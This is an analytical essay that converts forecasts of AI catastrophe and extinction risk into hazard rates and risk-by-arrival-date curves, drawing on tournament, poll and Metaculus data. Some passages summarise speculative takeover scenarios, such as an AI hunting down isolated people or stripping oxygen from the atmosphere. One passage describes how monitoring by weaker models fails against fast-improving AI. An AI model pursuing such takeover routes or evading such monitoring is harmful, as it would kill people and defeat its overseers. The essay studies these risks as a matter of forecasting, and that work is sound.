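| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 0.0025% | 0.054% | 0.039% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.0013% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
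| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.044% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Nuclear catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% | 0.063% | 0.067% | 0.045% |

The nuclear hazard is nearly flat, as expected for a state risk that has existed since the Cold War. The AI hazards all start very low and then rise, by a factor of five for the experts' catastrophe forecasts and more than a hundred for the superforecasters' extinction forecasts. The rise is unlikely to be just a result of how people answer when asked about three dates, because the same superforecasters gave a different pattern for nuclear weapons.

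Spreading the superforecasters' 0.38% probability of AI extinction by 2100 evenly over the 78 years gives 0.039% by 2030, about 390 times their actual forecast. Under a constant hazard rate, the other 2100 forecasts for AI imply 2030 probabilities that are 22 times the superforecasters' figure for catastrophe, 16 times the experts' figure for extinction and nearly four times the experts' figure for catastrophe. For nuclear catastrophe, the same method gives 0.42% by 2030, not far from the actual forecast of 0.5%.

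The rule does much better for 2050. Applied to the figures for 2100, it gives 0.77% for the superforecasters' catastrophe forecast (they said 0.73%), 4.5% for the experts' catastrophe forecast (they said 5%) and 1.1% for the experts' extinction forecast (they also said 1.1%). These close matches are luck, because the hazard is far below average before 2030 and above average for the next twenty years, and the two errors roughly cancel by 2050. They don't cancel for the superforecasters' extinction forecast, where the rule's figure for 2050 is still four and a half times too high.

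### What arrival dates and lags would produce these hazards?

The tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by each date that AGI exists. According to Hadshar, the median superforecaster put this at 1% by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. The median AI expert said 9%, 46% and 87%, though only five experts answered.

On these figures, the experts' probability that AGI has arrived rises by 1.1 percentage points a year until 2030, 1.9 points a year from then until 2050, and 0.8 points a year after that. Their catastrophe hazard also rises after 2030 and falls after 2050, but it falls less steeply than the arrival rate. A lag between arrival and catastrophe would produce this difference, since some catastrophes after 2050 would come from AGI that arrived before then.

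A simple model makes this more precise by assuming that arrival carries the same eventual risk r whenever it happens and that every catastrophe comes exactly L years after arrival. The probability of catastrophe by year T is then r × F(T − L), where F(t) is the probability of arrival by year t, interpolated linearly between the three dates. With a risk of 15% and a lag of six and a half years, the model matches the experts' catastrophe forecasts for 2050 and 2100 and gives 0.25% for 2030, compared with the 0.35% they forecast. Matching their extinction forecasts requires a risk of about 4% and a lag of nine years.

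The superforecasters' probability that AGI has arrived rises by about one percentage point a year from 2030 until 2100. But the extinction hazard implied by their forecasts is more than four times as high after 2050 as in the twenty years before. The same model fits this with a 0.7% risk of extinction from AGI and a sixteen-year lag between arrival and extinction. With that lag, any extinction caused by AGI that arrived in the 2040s would come in the late 2050s or early 2060s, and there would be almost no chance of extinction by 2030.

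Hadshar's summary of the teams' arguments suggests why extinction might take so long. Several teams thought that killing nearly everyone would be extremely hard even for a very capable AI. One pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand in uncontacted tribes, so an AI would have to hunt down people who posed no threat to it. Some of the proposed ways around this problem are slow. An AI might remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, or cool the planet to benefit its servers, and either change would eventually affect even the most isolated people.

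A higher extinction risk from later AGI could also explain these forecasts, without a long lag. If extinction came immediately after arrival, the forecasts would imply a risk of 0.15% for AGI arriving between 2030 and 2050 and 0.64% for AGI arriving later. A forecaster could believe that, perhaps because they expect AI to control more factories and weapons by then. Forecasts for only three dates are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

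In the simple model, no lag fits the superforecasters' catastrophe forecasts. Their probability of AGI by 2050 is about 27% of their probability by 2100, but for catastrophe the figure is 34%. A lag could only push the risk later. The superforecasters may have thought that earlier AGI would be more dangerous, or that AI well short of AGI could kill a tenth of humanity, for instance by making a pathogen or a nuclear war more likely.

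The fall in the catastrophe hazard after 2050 is also less robust than the rise before it. Among the sixteen superforecasters in the top fifth for reciprocal scoring, the hazard rises slightly after 2050, from 0.023% to 0.028% a year. Among the five top-scoring AI experts, it roughly doubles, from 0.024% to 0.051% a year. Both subsets gave lower risks by 2100 (1.82% and 3%) than their full groups, and they put a larger share of that risk late in the century.

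### The follow-up survey

The tournament had no conditional questions about AI extinction. The organisers asked some in a survey between November 2022 and February 2023, which offered no prizes and involved no discussion. The first row of the next table shows the respondents' forecasts from the tournament, and the other rows show their answers to the survey.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
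|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Extinction by 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 3.8% | 15% |

The survey used the Future Fund's definition of AGI, roughly AI that can replace human workers cheaply. It defined the arrival of transformative AI as a year in which the world economy is more than 15% larger than in any previous year. The experts thought extinction was less likely given transformative AI than given AGI. This may be because the transformative AI condition excludes cases in which AI kills everyone soon after it arrives, before the economy can grow that much.

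The first two rows put a limit on timelines. Extinction following AGI by 2070 is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction by 2100, so for any one person

P(AI extinction by 2100) ≥ P(AGI by 2070) × P(AI extinction by 2100 | AGI by 2070)

Answers of 0.225% and 1% therefore imply a probability of AGI by 2070 of at most 22.5% (0.225 ÷ 1). The experts' answers of 2% and 6% imply at most 33%.

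Both groups appear to exceed their ceilings. Linear interpolation between the superforecasters' probabilities of AGI, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100, gives 43% by 2070. The same method gives 62% for the experts. At 43%, AGI by 2070 would contribute 0.43 percentage points to the risk of extinction by 2100, nearly twice the total risk that the superforecasters gave.

The answers to the survey's own timeline question remove the contradiction. Superforecasters put the probability of AGI by 2070 at only 13% and experts put it at 20%, both well under the ceilings. For a person with the superforecasters' median answers, AGI by 2070 contributes 13% × 1%, or 0.13 percentage points, to the 0.225%. The other 0.095 points come from worlds without AGI by then, where the risk would be 0.095 ÷ 87%, or 0.11%. So AGI by 2070 would make extinction about nine times as likely as no AGI by 2070. The experts' answers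 give an extinction risk of 6% with AGI by 2070 and 1% without it.

It is still odd that superforecasters gave 43% on one question and 13% on the other. The questions differ, since Bostrom might well recognise an AGI that was too expensive to replace workers. Only about thirty superforecasters answered the Bostrom question, compared with 78 for the survey. ChatGPT's release during the survey should, if anything, have raised the later figure.

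### Why the medians clash

Even if the two timeline questions had been identical, the ceiling would apply only to a single person's forecasts, because the product of a group's medians need not equal the median of its members' products. The three invented forecasters below are each consistent, and all believe that AI can cause extinction by 2100 only if AGI arrives by 2070.

| | AGI by 2070 | Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | Extinction by 2100 |
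|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Second forecaster | 40% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| Third forecaster | 5% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Median | 40% | 1% | 0.2% |

Dividing the median total by the median conditional risk gives 20% for AGI by 2070, half the true median of 40%. The two figures differ because a different person gave the middle answer in each column. The hazard rates above have the same weakness, since the median forecasts for 2050 and 2100 may come from different people.

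The remedy is to do the calculation for each forecaster and then take the median. In *Conditional Trees*, a later study from the same institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) measured how much various events would change each forecaster's mind before averaging, and they warn that working from group averages can give quite different results. Sometimes the order makes no difference. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about catastrophes by 2100 in a world of rapid AI progress, and the median answers were 10% from AI and 15% from any cause. The ratio of these medians is 67%, and the median of the experts' individual ratios is also 67%. But a reader who has only the medians cannot tell whether the two figures will match.

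The median also depends on which respondents are counted. It was 0.38% among all 88 superforecasters in the tournament and 0.225% among the 78 in the survey, so a difference of ten people lowered it by two fifths. Dividing 0.38% by 1% would put the ceiling at 38% instead of 22.5%, but would mix answers from two sets of people.

Rounding has a similar effect. People who think in whole percentages may write 1% when they mean something closer to 0.6%, which would make the ceiling 37.5%.

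A more serious problem is that the survey's conditional question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked for "the probability of human extinction" without mentioning AI as the cause. Hadshar treats the answers as AI risk and concludes that the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate when they assumed AGI. But in the tournament, the median superforecaster also put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%. If the respondents took the survey question literally, assuming AGI did not change their estimate of total extinction risk.

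There is no ceiling on that reading, because a 1% risk from all causes has to be compared with the 1% total, not with the 0.225% from AI alone. People probably differed in how they read the question. If half of the 1% is risk from AI, the ceiling is 45%, just above the 43% from the Bostrom question.

Some inconsistencies come from individual forecasters, not from combining their answers. The survey also asked for the probability of more than 15% growth in some year by 2100, which is the same event as transformative AI with thirty more years to happen. The median superforecaster gave it 3%, less than the 3.8% for 2070. The experts gave 5% by 2100 and 15% by 2070. If each person had given the later date at least as high a probability as the earlier one, the medians would have followed the same order. Assuming that the same people answered both questions, some of them must have contradicted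 themselves. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on any of the survey's answers, including the conditional ones.

### From 2100 to 2200

Despite that caveat, the answers for 2200 are the tournament's most direct evidence about lag. The superforecasters' conditional risk triples between 2100 and 2200, while the experts' barely rises.

A steady state risk would explain the superforecasters' answers remarkably well. On their tournament timeline, AGI that arrives by 2070 arrives in 2050 on average. That leaves fifty years until 2100 and 150 until 2200. A constant hazard that gives 1% over fifty years gives 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%, over 150. The implied hazard is 0.02% a year both before and after 2100. (A single danger with a lag of a century or so could produce the same numbers.)

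The experts' answers look much more like a transition. Their timeline puts the average arrival in about 2043, so the hazard is 0.11% a year from then until 2100 and falls tenfold, to 0.01% a year, over the following century. Even the one percentage point added in that century might not come from AI, since an asteroid or a nuclear war could also cause extinction.

This difference explains much of the disagreement between the groups. The experts' unconditional estimate for 2100 is nine times the superforecasters'. Assuming AGI by 2070 narrows the gap to a factor of six, and moving the deadline to 2200 narrows it to 2.3. So the groups disagree more about how quickly a catastrophe would follow AGI than about when AGI will arrive.

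In April and May 2023 the institute tested this with a smaller and much more intensive project. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI. Eight weeks of reading, calls and written debate did little to close the gap between their median probabilities of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics started at 0.10% and finished at 0.12%, while the concerned participants started at 25% and finished at 20%.

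The two groups' estimates of the chance that powerful AI arrives by 2100 explain almost none of that gap. The sceptics put a 90% chance on AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group put 88%. Dividing by these figures raises the sceptics' 0.12% to 0.13% and the concerned group's 20% to 23%. Timelines for still stronger AI do matter. Rosenberg and colleagues write that the key causes of the disagreement include how long AI will take to far surpass humans in all relevant domains, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

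The groups' answers were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad on average at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. The concerned group placed most of this risk before 2100, whereas the sceptics spread it more evenly over the millennium. When asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450.

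The sceptics' 30% includes many outcomes that are not existential catastrophes, so dividing 0.12% by it would understate the share of long-run harm they expect before 2100. A closer match is the chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years at some point before 2100, which the sceptics put at 1% and the concerned group at 32%. On that measure, about a thirtieth of the sceptics' long-run risk comes before 2100, compared with four fifths of the concerned group's.

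Some of this lag depends on how arrival is defined. The sceptics argued that AI would need physical as well as cognitive abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still need people. If they dated arrival from an AI that had overcome both limits, their lag might be far shorter than four centuries, but they would also have to give arrival by 2100 a much lower probability than 90%.

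McCaslin and colleagues found something similar when they asked eight superforecasters which events would change their estimates of AI extinction by 2100. They scored the value of learning whether each event had happened as a percentage of the value of learning whether the extinction itself happens. The score was 6.3% for AI causing large-scale deaths and meeting an ineffectual response, and 0.14% for machines reaching parity with human intelligence. A low score can also mean that someone is already sure whether the event will happen, but this one is consistent with the superforecasters not finding the arrival of AGI very alarming in itself.

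### Estimates from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely an AI catastrophe was by each of the tournament's three dates, using nearly the same definition of catastrophe as the tournament. They answered for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and in the rapid-progress scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The institute does not give hazard rates. The rates here are calculated from its forecasts, counting four and a half years from the survey to the end of 2030.

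| Scenario for 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Yearly hazard to 2030 | Yearly hazard 2030–2050 | Yearly hazard 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 0.018% | 0.046% | 0.020% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

Because the rapid scenario fixes the arrival date, it isolates the lag better than anything in the tournament. Only a tenth of the risk by 2100 falls before the end of 2030, and half falls after 2050, at least twenty years after AI has matched the best humans. The hazard only halves after 2050, whereas a pure transition risk would have disappeared by then unless the transition took decades. In the slow scenario, the hazard again peaks between 2030 and 2050, presumably because most of the experts expect more powerful AI to arrive in that period.

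Turning these figures into an unconditional forecast requires a probability for each scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* gave a figure of 23% for rapid progress by 2030, but this was the share of the panel that panellists predicted would later choose the rapid scenario as the best description of the world. Someone might expect 23% of the votes to go to a scenario they think has almost no chance of winning, and the institute revised its text after readers objected. Without scenario probabilities, the figures give only a range for the unconditional risk by 2100, from 2% to 10% if the risk with moderate progress is between the other two. That is below the 12% from the tournament's AI experts, but the panels are different, so it doesn't show that anyone has become less worried.

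AGI timelines have moved earlier since the tournament. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, the median superforecaster gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it comes, expected it in 2047. This implies about a 40% chance by 2047, roughly double the tournament's 21% by 2050, although the definition of AGI has changed.

They had good reason to revise their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four such measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and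 experts had given them 24.6%.

Correcting the superforecasters' AGI timeline raises their estimate of extinction risk but leaves it below the experts'. Suppose AGI has a 63% chance of arriving by 2070, as the experts' 2026 forecasts imply, and the risk of extinction by 2100 is still 1% if AGI arrives by 2070 and 0.11% if it doesn't. The total risk is then 0.63% + 0.04%, or 0.67%, three times the original 0.225%. If AGI were certain to arrive by 2070, the risk would be 1%, half the experts' unconditional estimate. If it arrived as early as 2030, a hazard of 0.02% a year would accumulate over seventy years to 1.4%.

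The resolved questions give little help in judging whether to trust the 1%, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on them and beliefs about long-term risk. More questions resolve in 2030, including the one about Bostrom, where superforecasters gave "yes" a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%. A "yes" would be strong evidence against the superforecasters' timeline, but it would not test their view that AGI could arrive and leave almost everyone alive for generations.

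## Risk by date of arrival: Lifland's poll and the Metaculus question

The tournament's forecasts for three dates could not distinguish a long lag from a greater danger in later AGI. In September 2022, while the tournament was still running, Eli Lifland asked directly how the danger depends on the date of arrival. He polled readers of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss AI risk. The poll, *Forecasting thread* (2022), asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI if AGI arrived in each of five periods, with no deadline for the catastrophe. Each answer is therefore a point on the conditional risk curve.

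A single figure for "risk given AGI" is an average of the risks at different arrival dates, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each date is. Someone with a different timeline can reuse the figure only if the risk is the same at every date, and in Lifland's estimates it varies. Lifland published both the risks and the weights, so readers can replace either and keep the other.

| Arrival of AGI | Risk if it arrives then | Probability that it arrives then | Product |
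|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% | 0.65% |
| 2025–2029 | 60% | 8% | 4.80% |
| 2030–2039 | 55% | 28% | 15.40% |
| 2040–2059 | 50% | 25% | 12.50% |
| 2060 or later | 45% | 38% | 17.10% |
| Total | | 100% | 50.45% |

Lifland started from an overall risk of about 50% and built the curve by asking which of the good futures depend on having more time. In 10% of all futures, aligning AI is fairly easy, and the date hardly matters. In another 20%, researchers manage it through hard technical work, probably with a lot of help from weaker AIs, and extra years are likely to help. In the last 20%, companies and governments also slow down and spend a long time with systems that are useful to study but can't yet cause a catastrophe. Lifland was unsure whether later arrival makes this last outcome more likely. The leading developers by then might not care about alignment at all, but there would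 probably be more small disasters first to warn people. He thought the date mattered "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount".

The probabilities of arrival add up to 100%, so they assume that AGI will arrive eventually. In Samotsvety's survey of the same month, Lifland gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe. The table has 62% by 2060, which leaves 18% for 2060 to 2100 and 20% for later or never. If that 20% is all for never, the total risk is 41% instead of 50.45%, so 50.45% is only a rough estimate.

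### The other answers

Between 38 and 41 people answered each question. Two people seem to have voted twice, so each person's answers are averaged and counted once. The two websites shared one poll, which confused at least one reader. The median risk was 86% for arrival before 2025, then 72%, 65%, 45% and 32% for the later periods. The lowest answer was 2% or 3% in every period. The highest was 99% for the first two periods and 63% for the last.

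Lifland's curve is unusually flat. Lifland's estimate of the risk falls by less than a third from the first period to the last, while the median respondent's falls by nearly three fifths among the 34 people who answered for both. Of those 34, 32 thought later arrival safer. The other two thought it much more dangerous, raising their estimates from 25% to 45% and from 28% to 63%.

The respondents were people who read such websites and chose to take part, so their probabilities are weak evidence of what experts in general believe. The poll also did not define AGI, and Lifland told one reader that he was not confident the first misaligned AGI would be enough to cause an existential catastrophe, especially if the term includes fairly weak systems.

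In October 2022 the poll became a forecasting question on Metaculus, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022). It uses the same periods, except that the last one ends in 2099. In October and November 2025, the forecast risk was 50% if AGI arrived before 2025, 50% for 2025–2029, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040–2059 and 15% for 2060–2099.

These figures appear under the heading "My Prediction", but a visitor who has made no prediction presumably sees the community's forecast there. The two figures of 50% are probably real forecasts rather than the starting position of a slider, because an observer at another date found answers ranging from 50% down to 9.3%. The low end probably differed between the two dates. The question closes in 2125, so nobody will score the forecasts for a long time.

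The undefined threshold matters more here than in Lifland's poll because the Metaculus curve drops sharply at 2030. Forecasters on another Metaculus question estimated a gap of 28.7 months between a weak form of AGI and the first superintelligence. If weak AGI came in the middle of 2028, superintelligence would follow near the end of 2030. For the same sequence of events, a forecaster who counts weak AGI as the arrival would look up a risk of 50%, and one who counts superintelligence would look up 28%.

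### The same curves with a shorter timeline

Lifland's 2022 weights give only a 9% chance of arrival before 2030. Many forecasters now expect AGI much sooner, and Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows down. The next table uses an invented timeline, shorter than Lifland's but less extreme than Jurkovic's, with a 40% chance of arrival in 2025–2029, 35% in the 2030s, 15% in 2040–2059 and 10% later. Its middle column shows the median of the totals calculated separately for each of the 31 people who answered all five of Lifland's questions. Apart from Lifland's own 50.45%, none of the table's totals comes from Lifland, the respondents or Metaculus.

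| Eventual risk | Lifland's curve | Median respondent | Metaculus curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Lifland's 2022 timeline | 50% | 50% | 22% |
| With the shorter timeline | 55% | 63% | 34% |

Lifland and the median respondent agree almost exactly on the first timeline and differ by eight points on the second. Someone who saw only their "risk given AGI" in 2022 would have thought they held the same view. The Metaculus total rises by half because its curve is much higher before 2030, a period to which Lifland's timeline gives almost no weight.

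An estimate of the risk by a fixed date would change much more. On Lifland's curve, the ceiling on the risk of catastrophe by 2040 rises from 21% to 43%, while the total risk over all time rises by a tenth.

The Metaculus curve is also hard to reconcile with another forecast on the site. In October 2025, 142 forecasters gave a 2% chance of yes on a question by will_aldred (2024), *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* If total existential risk is 22–34%, this would mean that fewer than one existential catastrophe in ten kills everyone within five years of AGI. That is possible if most existential catastrophes leave people alive, but the gap is far wider than the one between Paul Christiano's estimates for a ruined future and for mass death, which differ by a factor of about two.

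Metaculus's forecasts for 2100 disagree more plainly. Its forecasters have given a 2% chance that AI reduces the population below 5,000 by then, but only a 0.3% chance that humans go extinct from any cause. Both can be right only if, in at least 85% of the cases where AI kills nearly everyone, a few survivors or their descendants are still alive in 2100. A third set of questions implied a 12% chance that the population falls by more than 95%, or under 4% when Metaculus gave more weight to forecasters with better records. The forecasts were made on different dates, but no ordinary change of opinion explains the fortyfold gap between 0.3% and 12%.

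One likely reason is that nobody gains anything by answering these questions well. Forecasters have joked about betting low on extinction because they won't be around to lose points, and one reported that a single comment had moved the community's estimates by about 10%. It seems unwise to rely much on the exact height of the Metaculus curve. Its downward slope has better support, because nearly all of Lifland's respondents also drew downward-sloping curves.

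### Arguments for a falling curve, and against

Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It concludes that the risk of an AI takeover is probably lower in the later ones, partly because the field of AI safety is growing quickly and eight or eighteen more years would also bring progress in cybersecurity, philosophy and other subjects that might help.

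The rest of the reason is how fast AI improves after it arrives. The most practical methods for controlling a powerful AI use weaker, trusted models to monitor it, train it and harden important systems against it. These methods work less well if each model is far stronger than the last. Forethought expects slower progress after a late arrival, partly because whatever delayed AI (each improvement being hard or expensive) would also slow later improvements.

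But the current way of building AI may be unusually safe. Today's models learn from human writing before they are trained to act, so they start with some grasp of human values, unlike a system trained from scratch to win strategy games. If AGI comes soon, it will probably come from current methods, while AGI in 2045 might come from less safe ones. Forethought finds this the most convincing argument for lower risk on short timelines but does not think it outweighs the opposing arguments.

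The answer also depends on which catastrophes count. Two people connected with the note, Mia and Will, estimated the chance that fewer than twenty people end up controlling nearly all the world's resources, assuming no AI takeover. Mia put it at 24% if transformative AI arrives in 2027, 20% for 2035 and 25% for 2045, and Will at about 20%, 13.5% and 20%. Sudden progress makes a coup easier in the 2027 case. In the 2045 case, China is more likely to be in the lead, which they think makes such a concentration of power more likely. Someone who counts this outcome as an existential catastrophe could have a risk curve that falls for a decade and then rises. Forethought warns that the estimates are rough and that the same people might have ranked the dates differently on another day.

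McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* estimates that alignment research alone lowers the risk by about one percentage point for each year superintelligence is delayed. The decline is linear as a compromise between opposing effects. Progress will slow once researchers have solved the easy problems, but there will be more researchers, and their experiments will become more relevant as the systems they study come to resemble the dangerous ones. McAleese also describes how delay could increase the risk: if chips keep getting cheaper while nobody builds superintelligence, many more groups will eventually be able to afford it, including small ones with no safety team.

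A delay also leaves humanity exposed to everything else for longer. Let B(t) be the probability that no other catastrophe happens before AI arrives in year t, and h the yearly hazard from those other catastrophes. If the arrival of AI ends the other dangers, as McAleese assumes of an aligned superintelligence, then

P(no catastrophe) = B(t) × [1 − r(t)]

and a short delay raises this probability as long as the curve is falling faster than h × [1 − r(t)] a year. The hazard has to be multiplied by 1 − r(t) because an asteroid costs nothing extra in a future that AI was going to ruin anyway. McAleese puts the break-even point at a background risk of roughly 1% a year. With this correction, and the 46% that McAleese's line gives for arrival in 2026, it is 1.9%.

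No estimate of the background risk comes close to the break-even rate. McAleese puts the combined risk from nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural disasters at 0.003% a year. Mia and Will's estimates for other catastrophes, mainly wars and engineered pandemics, imply a much higher annual risk. If AI research is automated in 2045 instead of 2027, Mia's estimated chance of avoiding such catastrophes falls from 97% to 95%, and Will's falls from 98.5% to 95.5%. If the longer wait explains the whole difference, Mia's figures imply a risk of 0.12% a year and Will's imply 0.17%, both less than a tenth of the break-even rate.

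The comparison is closer when the other danger is also a transition. McAleese combines Toby Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and for unforeseen or little-studied technologies into a risk of about 8% this century, not far below Ord's 10% for AI. A trustworthy AI that arrived first might protect against all of these. Suppose that Ord's 1 in 30 risk from engineered pandemics falls entirely in 2035. If AI arrives in 2034, at 38% risk on McAleese's line, the chance of a good outcome is 62%. Waiting until 2036 cuts the AI risk to 36% but adds the pandemic risk, so the chance of a good outcome is 64% × 29/30, or 61.9%, and the two extra years of alignment research bring no net gain. A two-year delay that ended in 2034, or began after 2035, would have raised the chance of a good outcome by about two percentage points.

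### Learning that AGI is early, and making it early

These calculations all assume that changing the date of arrival changes the risk as the curve shows. Lifland and Metaculus instead asked forecasters for the risk if AGI arrives in a given year, such as 2028. To answer, a forecaster can imagine learning that AGI has arrived in 2028 and work out what else is probably true. One likely inference is that AGI was easy to build, in which case it may also be easy to improve. Forethought's argument that progress would be slow after a late arrival relies on the same kind of inference. That inference would not hold if AGI arrived late because work had stopped for ten years, since stopping work would not make AGI any harder to build.

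Suppose AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build, and it can arrive early or late. The numbers are invented.

| | Chance of early arrival | Risk if early | Risk if late |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is easy to build | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| AGI is hard to build | 20% | 30% | 20% |

In both rows, delay lowers the risk by ten percentage points. But four fifths of early arrivals happen where AGI is easy, so the risk given early arrival is 80% × 60% + 20% × 30%, or 54%. Four fifths of late arrivals happen where AGI is hard, so the risk given late arrival is 20% × 50% + 80% × 20%, or 26%. A perfectly informed forecaster would give these two figures in Lifland's poll. A reader who took the 28-point difference between them as the benefit of delay would overstate that benefit by 18 points.

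Statisticians mark the difference with a "do" operator, which stands for setting something by intervention. With d for how difficult AGI is to build,

P(catastrophe | arrival in t) = Σ P(catastrophe | arrival in t, d) × P(d | arrival in t)

P(catastrophe | do(arrival in t)) = Σ P(catastrophe | arrival in t, d) × P(d)

The only change is in the last factor. Observing the date changes the probability that AGI is easy, and setting the date does not.

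The observational curve is the right one for converting forecasts, and the linking formula uses the same kind. In the example, early and late arrival are equally likely overall, so the total risk is the average of 54% and 26%, which is 40%. With this curve, the estimated risk can also fall without anyone acting to reduce it. If AGI has not arrived by 2030, removing the first period from the shorter timeline and rescaling the probabilities of the rest lowers the Metaculus total from 34% to 23%.

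Reweighting an old curve with a new timeline, as above, is less safe, though. It works only if whatever changed the timeline has no other bearing on the danger. Suppose new evidence raises the chance that AGI is easy from 50% to 90%. Early arrival is now 74% likely, and the old curve gives a total risk of 74% × 54% + 26% × 26%, or 47%. The true figure is 54%, because easy AGI, the more dangerous kind, now accounts for almost all early arrivals and many late ones. Much of the recent shortening of timelines comes from watching AI speed up AI research, which is also evidence about how fast progress would be after arrival. Lifland's 55% and the Metaculus 34% may therefore be too low for someone whose timeline has shortened for that reason.

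Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, gives a reason to doubt that the arrival date alone is a good guide to the risk. She suspects that many people who are not very worried about extinction now expect AGI within ten years or less, but think it will take a long time after that to transform the physical world. Someone who is terrified of extinction can expect AGI on the same date. A poll could distinguish between these views by asking about the speed of progress as well as the date.

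The bias can also understate the benefit of delay. If AGI arrives late because today's methods failed and developers switched to more dangerous ones, the observational curve will look flat or even rise. A pause would not cause the methods to fail, so it could reduce risk by more than the curve indicates. AGI may also arrive late because governments cooperated to slow it down, or because a war destroyed chip factories. McAleese points out that a war would make later cooperation harder. So even a curve for deliberate delays would need to specify who causes the delay and how.

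It would also need to specify when the delay happens. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend the time on alignment. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the day were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangerous ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, a year's delay in 2023 would affect the risk very differently from one in 2027, even though both move AGI's arrival by one year.

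### Six weeks of training, three days of delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that the main purpose is to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the file of numbers a thief would need to run it), and that no incident prompted the decision.

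McAleese's curve falls one point a year, so someone using it might put this at 0.12 percentage points, the decline over six weeks. The Metaculus curve falls 22 points between the middle of 2027 and the middle of the 2030s, so the decline over six weeks would be about 0.34 points.

Both answers assume that delaying one training run delays the arrival of dangerous AI by the same amount. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay of only two to three days for dangerous capabilities, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, and it includes most of the work that leads to the next advance. For a delay of two and a half days, the same curves give 0.007 and 0.02 percentage points.

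Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. If the company kept this up, it would delay arrival by more than the previous step, because the wait would apply to each new model. The length of the delay depends on which threshold counts as arrival. Lifland's median estimate is about two weeks for AI that fully automates AI research and four weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's model and get 37 days for superintelligence. They conclude that even a 60-day wait, the low end of what Amodei wants the law to require, would add far less than the year or two he hoped for.

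Multiplying any of these figures by a slope from Metaculus or Lifland's poll does not give the value of the policy. A forecaster who put the risk at 50% for the late 2020s and 28% for the 2030s was comparing worlds that differ in how hard AI is to build, who builds it and what governments have done. Anthropic's decision did not change how hard AI is to build, and it had very little effect on the other two.

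It may have changed the risk in ways that the arrival date doesn't capture. Six weeks of work on alignment and security could make the next model safer even if dangerous AI arrived on the same day. Amodei makes a broader form of this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. A curve that plots risk against arrival date alone doesn't account for those choices.

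The delay could also do harm. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, imagines a developer that thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds the decisive system quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. For that developer, each percentage point increase in the chance that the rival builds the system instead adds 0.2 points of risk, nearly thirty times the risk that a delay of two and a half days removes on McAleese's curve. Another commenter, Archimedes, wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a model and would have moved on to the later stages of training anyway, in which case there may have been no real delay.

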